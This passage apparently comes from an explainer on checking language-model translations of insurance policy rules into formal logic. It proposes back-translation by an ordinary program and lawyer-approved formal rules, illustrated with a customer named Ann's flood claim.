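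One practical safeguard is to translate the formula back into English with an ordinary program instead of a language model. The task is simple enough for this, and Brunello and colleagues wrote such a program for their tests. In Ann's case, a program like theirs would turn the faulty formula into "For any x, if x is a policy from before June, then x covers floods." Even without knowing any logic, the insurer could compare this with the original sentence and notice that "only" was missing.

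The insurer could also reduce how much the model has to translate. A lawyer could approve a formal version of each policy rule and its vocabulary once, and the company could reuse them for every claim. The model would then translate only the facts of each claim, such as the date of Ann's policy and the cause of the damage. This would work even if the model's formal and prose reasoning had nothing in common. But it wouldn't verify the answers the same model gives customers directly in prose, because those don't go through the checker.
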